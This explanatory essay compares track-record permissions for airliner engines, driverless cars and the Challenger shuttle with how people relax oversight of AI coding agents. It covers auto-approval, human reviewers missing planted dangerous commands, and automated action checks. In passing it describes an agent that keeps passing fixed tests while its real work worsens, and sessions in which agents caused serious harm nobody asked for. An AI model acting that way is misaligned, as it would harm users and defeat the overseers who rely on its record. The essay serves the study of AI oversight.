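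Requiring a review before any withdrawal makes sense because a small airline's shutdown rate is noisy. Suppose its engines run for 80,000 hours a year and have a true shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours. It would average 0.8 shutdowns a year but have a 19% chance of two or more, which would put it over the 0.02 limit. Automatic withdrawal would quite often ground good airlines. A review can distinguish two unrelated faults from two caused by the same bad batch of parts.

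### Why an engine's record carries over

An engine does the same work whether it is cruising two hours or half an hour from an airport. The distance changes how much harm a failure would do, but hardly affects how likely the engine is to fail. The rate of shutdowns on short flights is therefore good evidence about the rate on long ones. Drafting emails and making payments differ in the work as well as the stakes, so an AI system's record on one is weaker evidence about the other.

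Engines also change slowly, because the airline has to track parts so that each aircraft keeps its approved configuration. A hundred twin-engine planes flying 12 hours a day accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in about 15 weeks. An AI agent may build up a record of completed tasks even faster, but its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

Engine shutdowns are also easy to notice and rarely kill anyone, so regulators can count dozens of them and act before any passenger dies. When an agent pays a fraudster, however, the log entry may look like a success, and the first failure may be disastrous.

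ETOPS is therefore a good model for permission based on a track record, but mainly for AI systems with a fixed version, familiar inputs and failures that are visible and survivable. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for coding agents, in which an agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of tasks by meeting targets on a fixed set of tests. It would lose that autonomy automatically if later tests or evidence from real use fell below the threshold, for example after a model upgrade. The fixed tests are the weak point because an agent can keep passing them while its real work changes.

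### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in stages, under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state adopted them in April 2026. For ordinary cars, the main requirements are:

| Stage | Evidence the company needs first |
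|---|---|
| Road tests with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads, and a safety case |
| Road tests without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, reports on failures, and a safety case |
| Public deployment without a driver | A further 50,000 miles without a driver, reports on failures, and a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires reports for driverless testing to cover collisions, hard braking and failures of the driving system, so they include events that hurt nobody. A company can't charge for rides at either testing stage. Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 test miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states, and low-speed vehicles must drive 10,000.

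Fifty thousand miles provides very little evidence about serious crashes, which human drivers have about once in five million miles. Waymo's whole fleet drives 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. If a car drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate would still be about one per 17,000 miles, far worse than the rate for human drivers. The mileage can reveal that a car brakes for shadows or gets stuck at junctions, but confidence that it won't kill anyone has to come from the safety case.

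California's DMV in effect approves autonomous vehicles separately for each set of driving conditions, and its rules are stricter about changes to those conditions than about changes to software. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a new application before a company deploys its cars on a new type of road, in a new area, at different hours, or at a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. The company must also update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles.

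Ordinary software updates are not on the list. The company certifies that it will make the updates needed for safety and that it has validated its vehicles through its own tests. A release like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault would need no new application because it didn't change the roads or the hours. Requiring 25,000 miles for every update would delay safety fixes too. A better compromise might be to require every release to pass a short set of tests on rare situations, including encounters with school buses.

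The DMV can take back part of a permission. It may limit a fleet's size, restrict the hours, weather or types of road it operates in, or require a driver in the car. It may impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. A company can request a hearing, but the request doesn't suspend an immediate order. To get the restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

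Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This should put more violations on record before they lead to a crash, though only those an officer notices.

### How users relax their control of coding agents

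Most people use AI agents without a permit scheme. When Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026, the default setting asked users to approve each action. New users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

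According to Anthropic, experienced users interrupt the agent more because they stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, because someone who approves each action in advance has less need to interrupt. But they may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work, or because it makes more mistakes when nobody checks each step.

The rise in automatic approval could happen even if no one changed their habits. Suppose 100 people try an agent, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the start. If 50 of the other 80 dislike the agent and leave, automatic approval rises from 20% of users to 40%. An analyst would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether their trust grew. Judging whether that trust was justified would also require counting the harmful actions let through by users who approve automatically and by those who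 don't.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Earned trust should look like this, with people intervening less as results improve. But success on hard tasks doesn't measure how often the agent does damage, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical users.

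Anthropic also concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, even the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a larger problem is that METR's estimate was for a 50% success rate. An owner could reasonably let an agent attempt a five-hour task at those odds, but not deliver the result unchecked.

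Anthropic estimated that people had some involvement in 73% of the tool calls made by agents that customers built on its models. We can't tell from this figure whether a person reviewed the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible, since all of them could fall within the 27% that had no human involvement. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than for the simplest ones (87%), probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

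According to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), developers at the software company Zup also relaxed their oversight of a coding agent as they came to trust it. They typically began by confirming every file edit and command, then switched to a mode with few interruptions. Changes to the agent itself had to pass automated checks in two trial environments before reaching all users, but no similar test applied when a developer switched modes.

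### Reviewers who approve almost everything

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking many Claude Code users for approval by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the replacement, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks ones that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic mainly argued that human approval had stopped working, because users were approving 97% of requests and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

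Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully, because most requests are probably harmless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

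Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also got worse with practice, rejecting about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In this study, the testers caught few mistakes that the automated check missed. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

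The testers worked in an artificial environment where they couldn't break anything of their own, so they may have paid less attention than people protecting their own code. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if users interrupt it less. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

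Even if real users catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 40%, half the rate assumed in the company's review policy. Replacing their review with a better check is reasonable, but it's a different decision from trusting the agent more. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

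People seem to pay more attention when a request gives them something to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences, not danger. But an office that wants its clerks to notice a bad payment should probably show them the supplier, the amount and the reason for paying, and ask for their approval less often.

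### Why attention falls

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists found that people check an automated system less when its performance is steady. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did three flight-simulator tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines for them. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they noticed about a third of the engine problems it missed. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they noticed about 82%.

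People also miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Reviewers of an improving agent face the same change. If its failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, and their miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, uncaught failures fall from 1.6% of tasks to 0.3%. That is roughly a fivefold reduction, instead of the tenfold reduction there would have been if the miss rate had stayed the same. An owner could measure the current miss rate by slipping known errors into the review pile.

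*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined whether programmers who review proposed changes to shared code become less attentive over time. Their approval rate for changes written by AI agents rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July. In the same repositories, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

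But the agents' code may have improved. Several developers released better models during those months, and an honest reviewer would then approve more of the agents' code. The comparison with human code can't rule this out. Researchers could separate the two explanations by counting the faults later found in the approved changes. If faults rose along with approvals, the reviewers had become too trusting.

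Some developers admit to approving code they don't fully understand. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found it more demanding to monitor agents agreed more strongly that they had done this. Many of the developers evidently wanted more than a good track record before granting an agent more autonomy. When the researchers asked what would make them do so, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, but 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions.

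### What developers say about earned autonomy

In its constitution for Claude, a published statement of how the model should behave and why, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers irrevocable grants of high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. Until people can better verify an AI's values, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine their ability to correct it.

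The distinction between revocable and irrevocable permission is sound, because a track record can justify a permission only if somebody can withdraw it when the record worsens. But unlike ETOPS, which sets limits on engine shutdown rates, the constitution doesn't specify how much evidence would justify a particular increase in autonomy, or which failures would reverse it. This is partly because nobody knows how to measure a model's values. Without such thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the company gave a model more autonomy because the evidence improved or because customers wanted it.

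OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an older white paper, proposes basic practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. It also lists questions that developers would have to answer before the practices could become firm standards.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy need not rise with ability, because developers choose how much autonomy an agent has and can build a very capable agent that still asks for approval. This point is useful because describing oversight in terms of trust can make limits sound like a sign of distrust. An agent with a perfect record can still have a spending limit, just as a bank can require a second signature on an excellent employee's large transfers.

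### Oversight tied to the use

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system needs human oversight depends mostly on its purpose rather than its track record. Systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, for example, count as high-risk, and a hiring system remains high-risk even after a million good decisions. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The makers must also help those people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

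A system's record can still affect the form of the oversight, because the measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act is more specific for some uses. For example, two competent people must normally verify a match from certain remote face-recognition systems separately before anyone acts on it.

This approach avoids the main mistake in the office example, because hiring decisions are still reviewed no matter how many drafts succeed. But reviewers may stay busy checking easy cases on which the system has already earned looser oversight, and the experiments on attention suggest that they will check them badly.

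Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk duties, including human oversight, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither specifies when a clerk must approve an agent's payment. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so the office would have to set its own rule.

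### Challenger and the "safety factor of three"

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, but hot gas had leaked through. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but managers had kept approving launches.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, described the officials' reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. On one earlier flight, he wrote, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

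Feynman compared the O-ring erosion to a crack that goes a third of the way through a beam when a new bridge carries its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. The O-rings weren't designed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others, so the next flight might have three times as much erosion as the last.

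The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last one. NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. At the engineers' figure, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time, so the clean record barely favoured the managers' figure. After 24 successes, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per flight is 11.7%. Feynman noted a better guide, the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets, of which about one in 25 had failed. He thought a mature, carefully built rocket might have a failure rate below one in 100.

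Challenger's last launch also took place in conditions that the shuttle's track record didn't cover. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, reported that the air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch. Cold made the rubber O-rings slower to seal the joint. The 24 earlier successes had not tested the O-rings at that temperature, just as Ariane 4's flights had not tested Ariane 5's velocities.

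The standards had also slipped. The original rule for the shuttle's main engines was that two sample engines must each run for twice as long as the certified time. Inspectors had found cracks in turbine blades at 1,375 seconds of running time, but officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. They then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

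Feynman praised the team that checked the shuttle's flight software. The team treated every error found in testing as serious, and a separate group tested each release as a sceptical customer would. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the software had performed well for so long. Feynman opposed the cuts because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. An AI supplier would make the same mistake if it skipped full tests for a minor update because its system had a good record.

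### Near misses that feel like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this kind of reasoning in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety reviews before launching an uncrewed spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded without trouble, survived a design flaw by luck, or failed because of the flaw. People judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and more harshly after the failure.

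In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same odds of damage. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive.

Some of that extra confidence could be rational if the odds were uncertain. Suppose an operator thinks the chance of damage in each storm is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. After three storms without damage, the expected chance falls from 25% to 17% by Bayes' theorem. But if the stated odds are reliable, the rover avoided damage by luck, and the operator's estimate should stay the same. If the rover came back from each storm with a cracked wheel, the operator should become more worried, even though every trip counted as a success.

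The rules for twin-engine airliners count an engine shutdown even if the plane lands safely, so an airline can't record the flight as simply a success. An office with an AI agent that makes payments could likewise log a failure each time a clerk stops a bad payment or the bank happens to reject a transfer the agent sent to the wrong account.
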